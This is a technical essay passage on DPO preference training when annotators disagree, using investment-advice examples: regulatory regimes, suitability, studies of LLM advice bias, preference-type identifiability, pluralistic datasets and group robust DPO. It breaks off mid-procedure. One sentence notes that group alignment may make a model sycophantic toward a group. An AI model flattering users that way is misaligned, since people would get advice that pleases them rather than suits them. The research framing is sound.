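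A reviewer applying the EU rules has to reject B if it amounts to investment advice, even with the disclaimer, because the firm does not know the user's experience or risk tolerance. A reviewer at a UK firm with permission for targeted support may well prefer B, if the firm has defined this group in advance and has grounds for the suggestion. B gives the user something to act on, whereas A begins a longer and probably more expensive process that many people would abandon.

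The two reviewers rank A and B in opposite orders, but only the EU reviewer's ranking follows from a rule. Targeted support permits B but doesn't require it, so the UK reviewer's ranking is a judgement about what users find helpful. The first step of the four-step procedure would return "only A" for the EU group and "both" for the UK group.

### What pooling does to a legal duty

Suppose regime 1 requires the firm to ask questions first. In 98% of comparisons, its reviewers prefer the answer that asks first, and the other 2% are slips. Regime 2 allows either answer, and its reviewers prefer the one that asks first in only 20% of comparisons. If 70% of the comparisons come from regime 1, the pooled rate is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.746, and DPO fits a reward difference of log(0.746/0.254) = 1.08. With β = 0.5 and a reference policy that gives the two answers equally often, the trained model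 asks first with probability σ(1.08/0.5), or about 90%.

| Share of data from regime 1 | Pooled rate for asking first | Model asks first at β = 0.5 | Model asks first at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 99.96% | Practically 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | Practically 100% |
| 70% | 75% | 90% | Practically 100% |
| 50% | 59% | 67% | 97% |
| 30% | 43% | 37% | 7% |

The laws and opinions are the same in every row, but the model's compliance in regime 1 ranges from nearly complete to very poor. The share of data might depend on which office had staff available that month. Even in the 70% row, a firm with 10,000 such conversations a year in regime 1 would make a recommendation without asking in about 1,000 of them. A smaller β helps in the upper rows but makes the last one much worse.

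A model that always asked first would comply with both regimes, though it would disappoint users in regime 2. DPO does not search for this solution, because its loss gives a preference based on a legal duty the same weight as one based on convenience. Applying the strictest rule everywhere works only when the looser regime permits everything the stricter one permits. If one regulator required a risk warning in a form that another prohibited, no single answer could satisfy both.

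### Whether to learn a legal duty from comparisons at all

There is a reasonable case for including legal duties in preference data, because much of the law in this area consists of standards rather than specific instructions. Whether a broker had a "reasonable basis", or whether targeted support would leave someone in a "better position", cannot be decided by checklist. When one fund is cheaper, another is slightly less volatile, and both are defensible for a client, an experienced compliance reviewer chooses between them using professional judgement that nobody has written down. Comparisons are a practical way to collect that judgement, and a model given only the text of the rule may misapply it.

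A preference label does not record which version of the law the reviewer applied. In March 2026, a UK reviewer would have been right to reject a group-based recommendation because it lacked an individual assessment. By the second week of April, that label was out of date for a firm with permission for targeted support. A firm can amend a written rule on the day the law changes, but if it taught the model the requirement through comparisons, it would have to find and replace the affected ones and retrain the model. An auditor can also read a written rule, but can learn the effect of 50,000 comparisons only by testing the model.

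Learned compliance is also probabilistic. In the first row of the table, where every label comes from the right regime, the model still skips the questions in about one in 2,400 conversations. If the reference policy had asked first only once in 20 times, the same labels would leave a failure rate of about one in 127, because DPO starts from the reference policy's odds and adjusts them. That failure rate is acceptable for some duties but not for others.

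Most duties have a part that a firm can check and a part that calls for judgement, and it makes sense to handle them separately. Software can check whether the firm has recorded a client's risk tolerance and block a product recommendation if it hasn't, although deciding whether a sentence counts as a recommendation still takes some judgement. Reviewers who work under the relevant regime should decide whether the product suits the recorded profile, and their labels should be kept apart from everyone else's. Preference training is then used to choose among answers that the law already permits.

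### What makes investors different

Investors also differ in ways that mix rules and tastes, and some of the differences are simply facts about their finances.

| Attribute | Kind of difference | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal client category | Rule | Legal criteria, applied to the client's record |
| Capacity for loss | Fact | Income, savings, debts and dependants |
| Time horizon | Fact, or a plan the client can revise | The client's commitments and intentions |
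| Risk tolerance | Taste | The client's own answers, with some error |
| Sustainability preferences | Taste | The client's own answers |

EU law sorts clients into retail clients, professional clients and eligible counterparties, which are mostly banks and similar institutions. A private investor can ask to be treated as a professional if they meet two of three criteria: frequent large trades, a portfolio above €500,000, or at least a year of professional work in finance. A retired fund manager with €600,000 could qualify, and an adviser could then assume she has the relevant knowledge and experience. Under Regulation Best Interest, she is a retail customer whenever she uses a recommendation for personal purposes, however rich or experienced she is. The EU criteria may change, because the December 2025 political agreement also covers who counts as a professional, according to MLex's *EU retail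 investment deal reached between Parliament and member states* (2025).

Risk tolerance is how much uncertainty a person is willing to accept, and capacity for loss is how much they could lose without harming their standard of living. Capacity depends partly on the time horizon, which is how long they can leave the money invested, because someone who needs the money next year cannot wait for the market to recover from a fall. Tolerance and capacity often differ. A 35-year-old surgeon with no debts may hate losses that she could easily afford, while a pensioner who enjoys speculation may be unable to afford any losses.

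Risk tolerance also changes with the market. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) cites evidence that investors overstate it when prices are rising and understate it after recent losses. If a bank collects comparisons during a boom, its clients will therefore choose share funds more often than they would a year later. The repeat test over a few weeks would miss this.

Sustainability preferences are tastes about what the money finances, but MiFID II obliges advisers to ask about them, as Brühl, Radetzky and Stolper explain in *Shaping the Compass?*. The US list of items in an investment profile does not mention them, although a customer can raise them. A reviewer applying EU rules might therefore mark an answer down for not asking about these preferences, while a US reviewer would treat the question as optional.

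### What an investor likes and what is suitable

In the earlier example of 60% cautious and 40% growth investors, an ideal model would respect both types' preferences. Suppose that a quarter of the growth investors, 10% of all clients, will need their money within a year but still prefer the share fund. A method that identified every client's type perfectly would recommend the fund to them, even though it is unsuitable. The pooled model, which recommends the deposit account 96% of the time, would usually give them the right answer by accident.

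A developer can solve the problem of mixed preferences and still break the suitability rules, because what the model learns depends on the question that annotators answered. Annotators who are asked which answer they prefer will report their tastes. To collect judgements about suitability, the developer needs to ask which answer suits the client described, and to use annotators who know how to judge that.

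Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment suggests that clients are poor judges of the second question. After the interview, each participant discussed four companies with the chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and ranked them as investments. The team measured how well each ranking correlated with an expert's ranking for the same profile, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the exact reverse. The average correlation was 0.11 when the chatbot knew nothing about the profile, 0.48 when it had the results of a successful interview, and −0.23 after a failed interview. Personalisation based on wrong preferences therefore steered people towards the wrong companies.

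The participants hardly noticed, rating the personalised and ordinary versions about equally on whether the adviser understood their needs (5.72 and 5.76 out of 7). In a second comparison, they were more willing to use an extroverted chatbot than a conscientious one (5.46 against 4.89), although the rankings they made with the extroverted one agreed less with the expert's (0.12 against 0.26). With about 30 participants and only four companies per ranking, the gap in advice quality is weak evidence. The ratings are more troubling for preference training, because they are close to what a developer would collect by asking users which conversation they preferred. DPO on those labels would favour the extroverted manner regardless of the quality of the advice.

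### How language models advise different investors

Ross and Lo tested whether models take account of capacity as well as willingness. They gave 1,000 invented client profiles to four OpenAI models, GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4, and asked each model to choose a portfolio for each client from 20 products. Age, income, savings, debt, risk tolerance and other traits varied almost independently across the profiles. They then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict each allocation from the profile, and measured how much each trait contributed to the prediction.

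Stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the weight in predicting the share of money in equities with GPT-4o, 55% with the full-sized GPT-5.4, and 54% and 69% with the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4. Income contributed very little in most cases. When the researchers required the models to search the web first, the figure for risk tolerance fell to 81% with GPT-4o and 51% with GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4's portfolios became more alike across clients.

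Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse, and argue that no single trait should decide which portfolio is suitable, even if advisers disagree about the right one. Their measure needs careful interpretation, because relying heavily on one trait can be correct. Having an education goal accounted for 84% of the weight in GPT-4o's use of tax-advantaged accounts, but one of the roughly three such products on the menu was a college savings plan, which only makes sense for a client with that goal. The equities result is harder to justify, since a client's time horizon and finances should limit how much they put into shares.

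An earlier study, *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025), was more favourable. It asked 32 models for portfolios for 64 investor profiles and found the advice generally suitable, though biased towards investments from the client's home country. The profiles differed in risk preferences, country, sustainability preferences, gender and experience, but not in age, income or savings. The study could therefore show that models respond to what investors want, but not that their advice fits what investors can afford. Both studies are consistent with models that closely follow investors' stated preferences, and they differ mainly on whether that is enough.

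Models also infer people's preferences from facts about them. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had three models from 2024 answer the broker Charles Schwab's risk questionnaire while playing different investors, 100 times for each. Higher scores mean more tolerance for risk.

| Investor the model played | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
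| No description | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

The models answered about as cautiously for an investor with below-average wealth as for one described as risk-averse, although the prompt gave no information about the less wealthy investor's attitude to risk. That may be a sensible default, but it merges willingness to take risk with capacity to bear it, which regulators ask firms to assess separately. The first row also matters for training, because clients would get the model's default attitude to risk whenever opposing votes cancel. The models were answering a questionnaire in character, which is a different task from advising a client.

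Real users add another source of variation, because they describe themselves differently. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (*AI Financial Advice*, 2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for advice, sent them to GPT-5.2 and simulated the results of following the answers throughout a working life. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results. The advice mostly improved on what people do now. Over 99% of the simulated investors would hold some shares, mostly in diversified funds.

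When the simulation used the model's answers to requests written by women, the average share of risky assets was 3.5 percentage points lower than with its answers to requests written by men, and wealth at age 60 was 4.1% lower. Requests from people with low financial literacy led to a similar loss of wealth, also because the portfolios were less risky. For people who had never used AI for financial advice, the loss was 5.7%, mainly because the model advised them to save less. The simulation gave every group the same incomes and market returns, so the differences came from the requests and the model's answers to them.

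To separate the effect of who wrote the request from the effect of the gender label, the team took the requests that did not mention gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The remaining gap in risky assets was 1.46 percentage points, of which 0.92 came from who had written the request and 0.54 from the label alone. Fieberg and colleagues found no evidence of gender discrimination, but an effect of half a percentage point would be easy to miss with 64 profiles.

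The four-step procedure does not cover that half point. The model may be making a fair guess about an unstated taste or repeating a stereotype from its training data, and Choukhmane and colleagues leave the question open. Asking the client about her risk tolerance would remove the need to guess. Treating every request the same would not help with the larger part of the gap, because men more often mentioned shares and investment strategies, while women more often mentioned debt and deposits. Some of those differences reflect what the writers wanted, and some may reflect only what they knew to ask about.

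### Direct alignment on investors' risk preferences

*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) applies DPO to the risk preferences of 400 invented people rather than real investors. A language model wrote a paragraph describing each person, and the models to be trained, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, classified each person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. For a person labelled risk-loving, the preferred response was a statement such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles", and the rejected response expressed a different attitude. DPO then trained each model to produce the statement that matched each description.

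The team tested the result on new characters by offering them a series of gambles and estimating how heavily each character weighed losses against gains. A value of 1 means that losses and gains count equally, apart from some curvature in how the model values larger sums, and higher values mean greater aversion to losses. For characters who were supposed to avoid risk throughout, training raised the value from 0.32 to 0.55 with Llama and from 1.03 to 1.09 with OLMo. Even after training, Llama's cautious characters gave losses much less weight than gains.

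The labels are the larger weakness. Llama had classified 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men as risk-averse. Liu and colleagues point out that research on people also finds women more risk-averse on average, but an average difference does not justify labelling nearly every woman the same way. The model was then trained with DPO as if these guesses were correct. In terms of the earlier distinction, the labels replace each person's type with a stereotype of their group. The study does show that DPO can make a model's attitude to risk depend on a description in the prompt.

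The two uses that Bohne and colleagues proposed may still be untested. Published tests that use labels from reviewers under different regulators, or from real investors of different types, are hard to find and may not exist. A proper test would need reviewers from at least two regulatory regimes to judge the same pairs of answers, a lawyer's assessment of each pair for comparison, and investors whose finances and preferences are both on record.

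## Collecting comparisons that can reveal the groups

A developer has to decide what to record about each comparison before collecting any, because it is rarely possible to work out afterwards who made them. If the bank in the earlier example stores only the question, the two answers and the winner, it learns only that 58% of its clients prefer the deposit account. Labelling each client's answers with a random number would take almost no extra effort, and with two answers per client the bank could then see the disagreement behind the 58%.

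| What the developer records | What it can reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous comparisons | Pooled rates | The labels themselves |
| Two comparisons linked to one person | How much people disagree about a pair | An identifier for each person |
| Many comparisons per person | Each person's preferences, or at least their type | Fewer people for the same budget |
| The person's group | How groups differ on average | Personal data, and a label that may miss the real division |
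| A judgement from every group on every pair | Where the groups agree and disagree | One label per group for every pair |

### What a second comparison adds

Suppose every client compares the deposit account with the share fund twice, without remembering their first choice. Cautious clients pick the deposit account both times with probability 0.81 and growth investors with probability 0.01, so 49% of all clients pick it twice. If everyone shared one reward function, each client would pick it with probability 0.58, and only 0.58², or 34%, would pick it twice. The difference of 0.154 is the variance of the clients' individual probabilities of picking the deposit account.

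*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that no estimator of the usual kind, which minimises an average loss over the data, can recover the variance of people's reward differences from anonymous comparisons. The variance can be approximated if the data show which comparisons came from the same person. A model learns to predict how one person will choose in two different comparisons, and the developer then approximates the variance by giving the model the same comparison in both places, so nobody has to answer the same question twice.

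The approximation treats the logistic curve as a straight line, so it can be far off when people disagree strongly. For the bank's clients, it would give a variance of about 2.7, while the true variance is 4.6. A developer also can't tell from the variance which clients are cautious, but can use it to correct the training of a single policy.

### Why one choice between two cannot reveal the types

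To serve the types separately, a developer needs to know what each type wants. Chidambaram and colleagues ask when a developer can learn this if each person makes only one choice. In their model, a list of numbers ψ(x, y) describes the features of a response, such as its relevance, informativeness and style. A person's reward is a weighted sum of those features, v · ψ(x, y), where the preference vector v holds that person's weights.

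Suppose half the people have the vector v and the other half have −v, so that whatever one half likes, the other half dislikes equally. Take any two responses and write d for the difference between their features. The chance that a randomly drawn person prefers the first response is

½ σ(v · d) + ½ σ(−v · d) = ½ σ(v · d) + ½ [1 − σ(v · d)] = ½.

The result is the same for every pair and every v, so a population with strong opposite preferences produces the same labels as one in which everybody picks at random. If each person compares only one pair of responses, we cannot distinguish the two populations, even with infinitely many people.

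The problem also arises when the groups are unequal, as they usually are. If 60% of people have v and 40% have −v, the pooled rate is 0.6 σ(v · d) + 0.4 σ(−v · d), which equals 0.2 σ(v · d) + 0.8 × ½. The bank would see the same pooled rate on every pair if a fifth of its clients were cautious and the rest tossed a coin.

The paper's abstract extends this negative result to any finite amount of data per person, which is more than the proof shows. The half-and-half example no longer holds with a second linked comparison. If each person has a 90% preference in both comparisons, 41% of people will choose the responses that v favours both times, compared with 25% if everyone chose at random.

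### Why one choice among three can

Suppose the bank's clients now choose their favourite of three answers: the deposit account (A), the share fund (B) and the fund of small technology companies (C). Half the clients rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, and the reward falls by the same amount at each step down either ranking. Each client chooses an answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options.

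| Population | Any choice between two | A chosen from three | B chosen from three | C chosen from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite types, steps of 2.2 | 50% | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Opposite types, steps of 1 | 50% | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

When a person chooses between two options, reversing their rewards swaps the two probabilities, so people with opposite preferences cancel out. With three options, the reversal swaps A and C but leaves B in the middle, and people usually choose their favourite over B. The stronger the preferences on both sides, the fewer people choose B.

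Another possible explanation for the first row is that everyone likes A and C equally and dislikes B. The assumption of linear rewards excludes this. If B's features lie halfway between those of A and C, its reward must also lie halfway between theirs for every client, so B cannot be everybody's least favourite. Without that assumption, the bank could distinguish the two explanations by also asking some clients to choose between A and B alone. A would be chosen 50% of the time if the types are opposites and 82% of the time if everyone dislikes B.

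In 2012, Fox, Kim and colleagues proved a general result in econometrics that, under certain conditions, only one distribution of preference vectors fits the data when unlimited people each make one choice among at least three options. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for language models. It requires linear rewards, features that vary freely in every direction around a common point, and preferences that are independent of the items each person sees. It also excludes distributions with too many extreme preferences, but any distribution with a finite number of types meets this condition.

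### How far the conditions hold for language models

Linearity is a reasonable approximation for some reward models, which compute a score as a weighted sum of learned features. But the theorem assumes the features are known and fixed, and a language model trained with DPO has no such set of features. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open the question of more general rewards, although EM-DPO, their method for training on hidden types, does not require linear rewards.

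The condition on features is harder to meet, because text cannot vary by arbitrarily small amounts and responses from one model tend to vary in several ways at once. If every cautious answer in the dataset is also longer than the answer it is compared with, collecting more choices between these answers will not show whether people prefer caution or length.

The developer can largely secure independence by assigning prompts and responses at random. Independence fails when people write their own prompts. If cautious clients ask mostly about deposits and growth investors ask mostly about shares, each set of prompts could show 90% agreement, and the bank would see two topics with a consensus on each.

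The theorem is a good argument for showing people three responses rather than two, especially since Chidambaram and colleagues got better results with three in a simulation with two exactly opposite personalities. But it doesn't give the number of people a real dataset needs, or guarantee that the types a method finds are the real ones. The extra response also takes time to read, and the developer has to store all the responses each person saw, because the chance of choosing one depends on what else was available.

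### Many comparisons from each person

Choices between two responses are enough if each person makes many of them. Under linear rewards, the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one response is v · d, so each comparison gives one equation in that person's weights v. With three features, three comparisons can determine v if their feature differences d are linearly independent. With 4,096 features, it would take 4,096 comparisons, and more in practice, because the equation requires the probability that the person prefers a response, and a single choice gives only a yes or no. The required number grows as the reward model becomes more complex.

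Placing someone in one of a few known types takes far fewer comparisons. A cautious client is nine times as likely as a growth investor to choose the deposit account over the share fund. Three such choices would raise the odds that a client is cautious from 1.5:1 to about 1,100:1. This works only on prompts where the types disagree. If 2% of prompts are like this, a client would have to judge about 150 randomly chosen pairs to see three of them, so the bank should look for these prompts first and show them to everyone.

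People can also help reveal one another's preferences. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, analyses a model in which everybody's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, but the developer must learn both the features and each person's weights, or preference vector. The central result is that learning is efficient when the users' preference vectors together cover every direction of reward that could change which response is best. Vectors that span the whole feature space meet this condition, but that takes at least as many users as features.

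By this measure, two opposite types are not very diverse, because their vectors lie on one line. A model would learn about risk from the bank's cautious and growth investors, but very little about sustainability. A few clients who care about sustainability would add more than another thousand who differ only over risk.

When the condition holds, the total reward that users lose to wrong recommendations stays below a fixed limit, however long the system learns. Kang proves that when the condition fails, the worst-case loss keeps growing at least logarithmically for any learner that stays reasonably close to the reference policy. For a fixed dataset sampled from the reference policy, the condition means that a constant number of extra comparisons is enough to halve the error bound each time.

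These results assume that the developer knows which user made each choice, and that every user's best response beats the next by a clear margin. The second assumption is doubtful for text, where the best two answers may be almost equally good. The evidence is limited to simulations. In the main one, with ten users and ten features, the losses levelled off as predicted. But all the runs used the same population, which met the condition, so they did not test what happens without it. Kang notes that experiments on personalisation with language models have had mixed results. A lack of the right kind of diversity might explain some of the failures, but that remains untested.

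### Group labels and complete panels

A group label is more practical than an inferred type in one respect, because a firm often knows a new user's group before the user has chosen anything. Its value depends on how closely the groups match the types. Suppose the bank operates in two regions of equal size, where 70% and 50% of clients are cautious, and trains a separate model for each. With β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, the first model recommends the deposit account 99.9% of the time and the second does so half the time. Under the pooled model, growth investors got their preferred answer 4% of the time. Those in the second region now get it half the time, but those in the first get it only 0.1% of the time, because they are a smaller minority in their region than among all the bank's clients.

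Having every group judge every pair is the most informative option. It shows exactly where groups differ, and the differences can't come from groups having seen different pairs. For reviewers under three regulators, 10,000 pairs would need 30,000 labels, and the smallest team would have to judge as many pairs as the largest. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that a suitable loss can recover the policy that maximises average reward if each pair has a label from every type, rather than every group. This requires knowing the types, and the paper suggests questionnaires as one way to infer them.

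A developer can reduce the cost by having several people judge only some of the pairs. Ten votes on a pair are enough to tell near-unanimity from an even split, but not 58% from 50%, since the standard error is about 16 percentage points.

### Two datasets that keep track of people

HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset used in the earlier relabelling test, contains choices by 115 people but does not record who made each choice. Two more recent public datasets do. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the responses. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with annotators from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

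| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28 to $90 |

Both datasets show people up to four responses at a time, so they include the kind of choice the three-option theorem requires. PRISM participants spent 70 minutes on average, so their total pay was about £16,000. They rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike a choice, a rating can record how strongly someone feels, but one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60.

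PRISM also links the ratings to a survey of each participant's background and views. Most participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26. In the US sample, no model was the favourite in more than 45% of the sets of four that included it.

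Participants chose their own topics, so PRISM does not meet the independence condition. Kirk and colleagues tested whether age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted what people talked about. About 11% of the associations were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For instance, older people asked more about elections and travel. After the first turn, participants also saw responses only from the model they had rated highest, so their preferences affected what they judged next. Community Alignment is safer in this respect if a developer uses only the opening prompts that the researchers supplied.

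Differences in topic do not explain all the disagreement. Kirk and colleagues still found different preferences among people who wrote near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?" These small clusters of prompts also came from a demographic mix of people, so a developer cannot assume that each group asks its own set of questions.

### How well demographic labels predict preferences

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey that gives a better idea of how much a country label misses. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, with four responses per prompt in their own language, and picked the best response to each. The researchers had written or edited three of the four responses to express different values on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from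 an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression.

Every country had substantial numbers of people in all four combinations of values. Knowing that a user is Brazilian or French leaves much of the disagreement unexplained, and training a separate model for each country would still pool people with different values. These values were chosen for their breadth, though, and other labels may work better for other questions. For example, a regulator's jurisdiction should predict a reviewer's judgement of a legal duty much better than nationality predicts taste in prose.

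Detailed labels create a different problem by making the groups small. To estimate a group's preference on one pair to within five percentage points, a developer needs about 400 people from it. If the group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample would need about 20,000 people, so it makes more sense to recruit the group separately and correct for its true size in any pooled fit. Asking five reviewers 80 questions each cannot replace asking 400 people, because the result would mostly reflect those five. People in small groups are also easier to identify, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that privacy risks remain even though PRISM replaces names with codes.

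When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants from PRISM and scored the models from their ratings, the results were noisy, with collective preference spread fairly evenly among the top ten models. They also let samples of 100 people choose one model for everyone. In the US data, the models chosen by samples of white participants appeared to suit the whole population slightly better than those chosen by representative samples, but they left non-white participants worse off, which an average would have hidden.

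### When the responses are too alike

Even a perfect record of who chose what cannot reveal the groups if the responses do not differ on what the groups disagree about. For example, clients who compare two versions of the same advice to open a deposit account will split about evenly between them, whatever their attitude to risk.

Zhang and colleagues found this problem in 21 language models. They gave each model the survey prompts in English and used GPT-4o to classify the values in the responses. The models clustered at the secular, self-expressive end, in a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed. A set of four responses from the same model included a traditional response 15% of the time on average, and a response that emphasised security 30% of the time. More random sampling did not reliably help because it varied the wording more than the values.

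To fix this, the researchers used a single prompt to ask the model for four responses representing diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%, and the share with a response that emphasised security rose to 53%.

To see whether this affected training, the team had GPT-4o choose responses to PRISM prompts as though it cared about only one value. They then trained models on those choices with four methods, including DPO. Models trained on ordinary responses, even those from all 21 models, beat the original only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing about the value. Those trained on the diverse responses from one model won about 70% to 90% of the time.

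The same GPT-4o judge supplied the training labels and scored the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a consistent preference, but it doesn't show that people would like the trained models. A general request for diverse values may miss the disagreement that matters to a particular developer. The bank would do better to ask for answers that take different amounts of risk. More varied responses can change the ranking that a pooled fit produces, so diverse sampling works best when the developer also keeps the identifiers needed to separate the types.

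### Choosing whom to ask

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may want to use a language model to predict most of them from people's profiles. The predictions will be more accurate for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to allocate a limited number of human labels when accuracy varies in this way.

Their method scores each person by how accurately the training labels represent them, from 0 to 1. It then repeatedly buys the label with the greatest estimated benefit, which is roughly the product of three quantities:

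- the expected error in the predicted label, estimated with the help of other language models
- a fixed weight, which the developer can raise for a priority group
- a factor that is larger for people whose current score is low.

In one of the main settings, the priority group gets twice the weight, and the third factor is about 2.5 times as high for a person with a score of 0.7 as for one with 0.9. A badly represented person outside the priority group can therefore come before a well-represented member of it. If the developer drops the third factor but keeps the double weight, more than a third of the labels go to a group that makes up 10% of people.

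Ding and colleagues tested this on synthetic preferences from invented people. They simulated human labeling by revealing the dataset's own answers for 20% of comparisons. With those labels, DPO achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement in average prediction accuracy that it would have gained from every true label, while the strongest competing method achieved 50% to 59%. The results were similar for new people whose labels had not been available for selection.

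The choice of which group to prioritise made much less difference after training than before it. Doubling the priority group's weight improved the accuracy of that group's training labels by 9 to 10 percentage points when the third factor was absent. But in the two datasets where the team compared trained policies under four settings, no accuracy measure varied by more than 0.13 points for the people in the training data. Choosing informative labels helped everyone more than deciding whom to favour, at least for these invented people. Thirteen human raters also ranked responses by how well they suited the profiles. On average, they ranked the method's responses about level with those of a model trained on all the true labels, but they ranked the fully labelled model first more often (38% of the time against 27%).

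## Training when each person's group is known

If a firm has stored each person's group with their comparisons, it can treat conflicting preferences between groups as group differences rather than contradictions in the data. The simplest ways to use the group labels work with existing training methods.

### Three ways to use a group label

A developer can skip training and put a description of the group, or the text of the rule, in the prompt. This option takes the fewest resources and relies on what the model can already do. A developer with labelled comparisons can instead train one policy on all of them, naming the group in each prompt, or train a separate policy for each group. Separate policies are usually adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a shared model.

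| | Comparisons needed | If a rule changes | If a group is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description or rule text only | None for training, some for testing | Edit the text | Write another description |
| One policy, group named in the prompt | Some from every group | Replace that group's outdated labels, retrain, and retest every group | Add data and retrain |
| One adapter per group | Enough from each group on its own | Retrain one adapter | Train another adapter |

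Naming the group in the prompt lets the model behave differently under the two legal regimes in the earlier example. There, 98% of reviewers under regime 1 and 20% under regime 2 preferred the answer that asks questions first. Pooled training at β = 0.5, with 70% of the data from regime 1, produced a model that asked first about 90% of the time under both regimes. With the regime in the prompt, DPO fits a reward difference of 3.9 for regime 1 and −1.4 for regime 2, so the model asks first 99.96% of the time under regime 1 and 6% under regime 2. These rates don't depend on which regime supplied more of the data.

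This assumes that the model can treat the two prompts as separate problems, but it uses the same parameters for both. Sharing them helps where the groups agree, because comparisons from one group can teach the model to write clearly for all of them. Where the groups disagree, training on regime 2 may make the model less likely to ask questions under regime 1. Using a separate adapter for each group prevents this interference, but each adapter learns only from its own group's data.

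A developer can get by with fewer labels by collecting them only where the groups differ. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) builds training data for 13 demographic groups from survey answers, with 30 pairs per group for each question. It drops questions on which all the groups being compared have the same most popular answer, since these cannot teach the model to tell the groups apart. It also sets aside a fifth of the questions for testing before making any pairs, so the test measures whether the model has learned about the group rather than memorised its answers. As the title suggests, aligning a model with a group may also make it more inclined to tell the group's members what they want to hear.

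A new group may not need a full dataset. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) fine-tuned models on numerical survey data and found that they performed well on combinations of attributes missing from the training data. Some of the improvement carried over to open-ended answers. This suggests that models may be able to infer a new group's tastes from data on other groups, but a bank entering a new country could not infer that country's laws from those of its neighbours.

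### Whether training beats a description in the prompt

Recent tests suggest that describing a group in the prompt does little by itself. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared language models' judgements of texts with those of different groups of annotators, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. The profile helped base models, which have only learned to predict text. On average, it made almost no difference to instruction-tuned models, the kind that most people use. On the task where perspectives varied most, it made several of these models worse at representing the group. Larger models were no easier to steer.

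The paper also distinguishes errors in judging the text itself, which lower a model's score for every group, from failures to capture how one group differs from the others. Instruction tuning reduced only the errors that affected every group. Higher scores across all groups therefore don't show that the model has learned what distinguishes them.

*Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models' answers on personal choices and social norms with people's, and found that the effect of personas varied by country. Brazilian personas made almost no difference, while British and South African ones tended to make the match worse. Changing the prompt format altered the scores but not this general pattern. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), the best of nine personas raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting the tastes of the *New Yorker* cartoon contest's audience from 73.5% to 76.5%. The paper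 concludes that stronger methods such as fine-tuning are necessary, and reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4o outperformed the best human expert.

Training can teach a model to use the description. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) found, based on only a few sample answers, that a model trained with user descriptions in its prompts used them much better than the untrained model did. *A-IPO* (Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting and DPO on a benchmark of cultural preferences. With GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, the win rate was 48.2% with three examples in the prompt and 58.6% after DPO. With Pythia-2.8B, the two methods were about level, at 32.4% and 31.9%.

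*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes a trade-off between prompting, which is more flexible, and fine-tuning, which may give more stable and representative results but requires computing power and access to the model's weights.

These tests used descriptions of people rather than the rules a bank must follow. A model told that a client is Brazilian still has to guess what she wants, whereas a regulation specifies what to do. Prompting alone is therefore likely to work better for legal duties than the results above suggest, and a trained model should at least have to outperform it.

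### Group robust DPO

Even with the group in the prompt, a model may learn some groups' preferences less well than others', because they supplied fewer comparisons or because their preferences are harder to learn. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over all comparisons, so it can neglect a small group at little cost. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, proposed minimising the loss of the worst-off group instead:

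minimise over π the largest of L₁(π), L₂(π), …, L_K(π),

where L_g is the ordinary DPO loss on the comparisons from group g. Training on only the worst group at each step would make the policy swing between groups, so the method gives every group a weight and adjusts the weights gradually. In its simplest form, each round has four steps:

1. Calculate each group's average loss.
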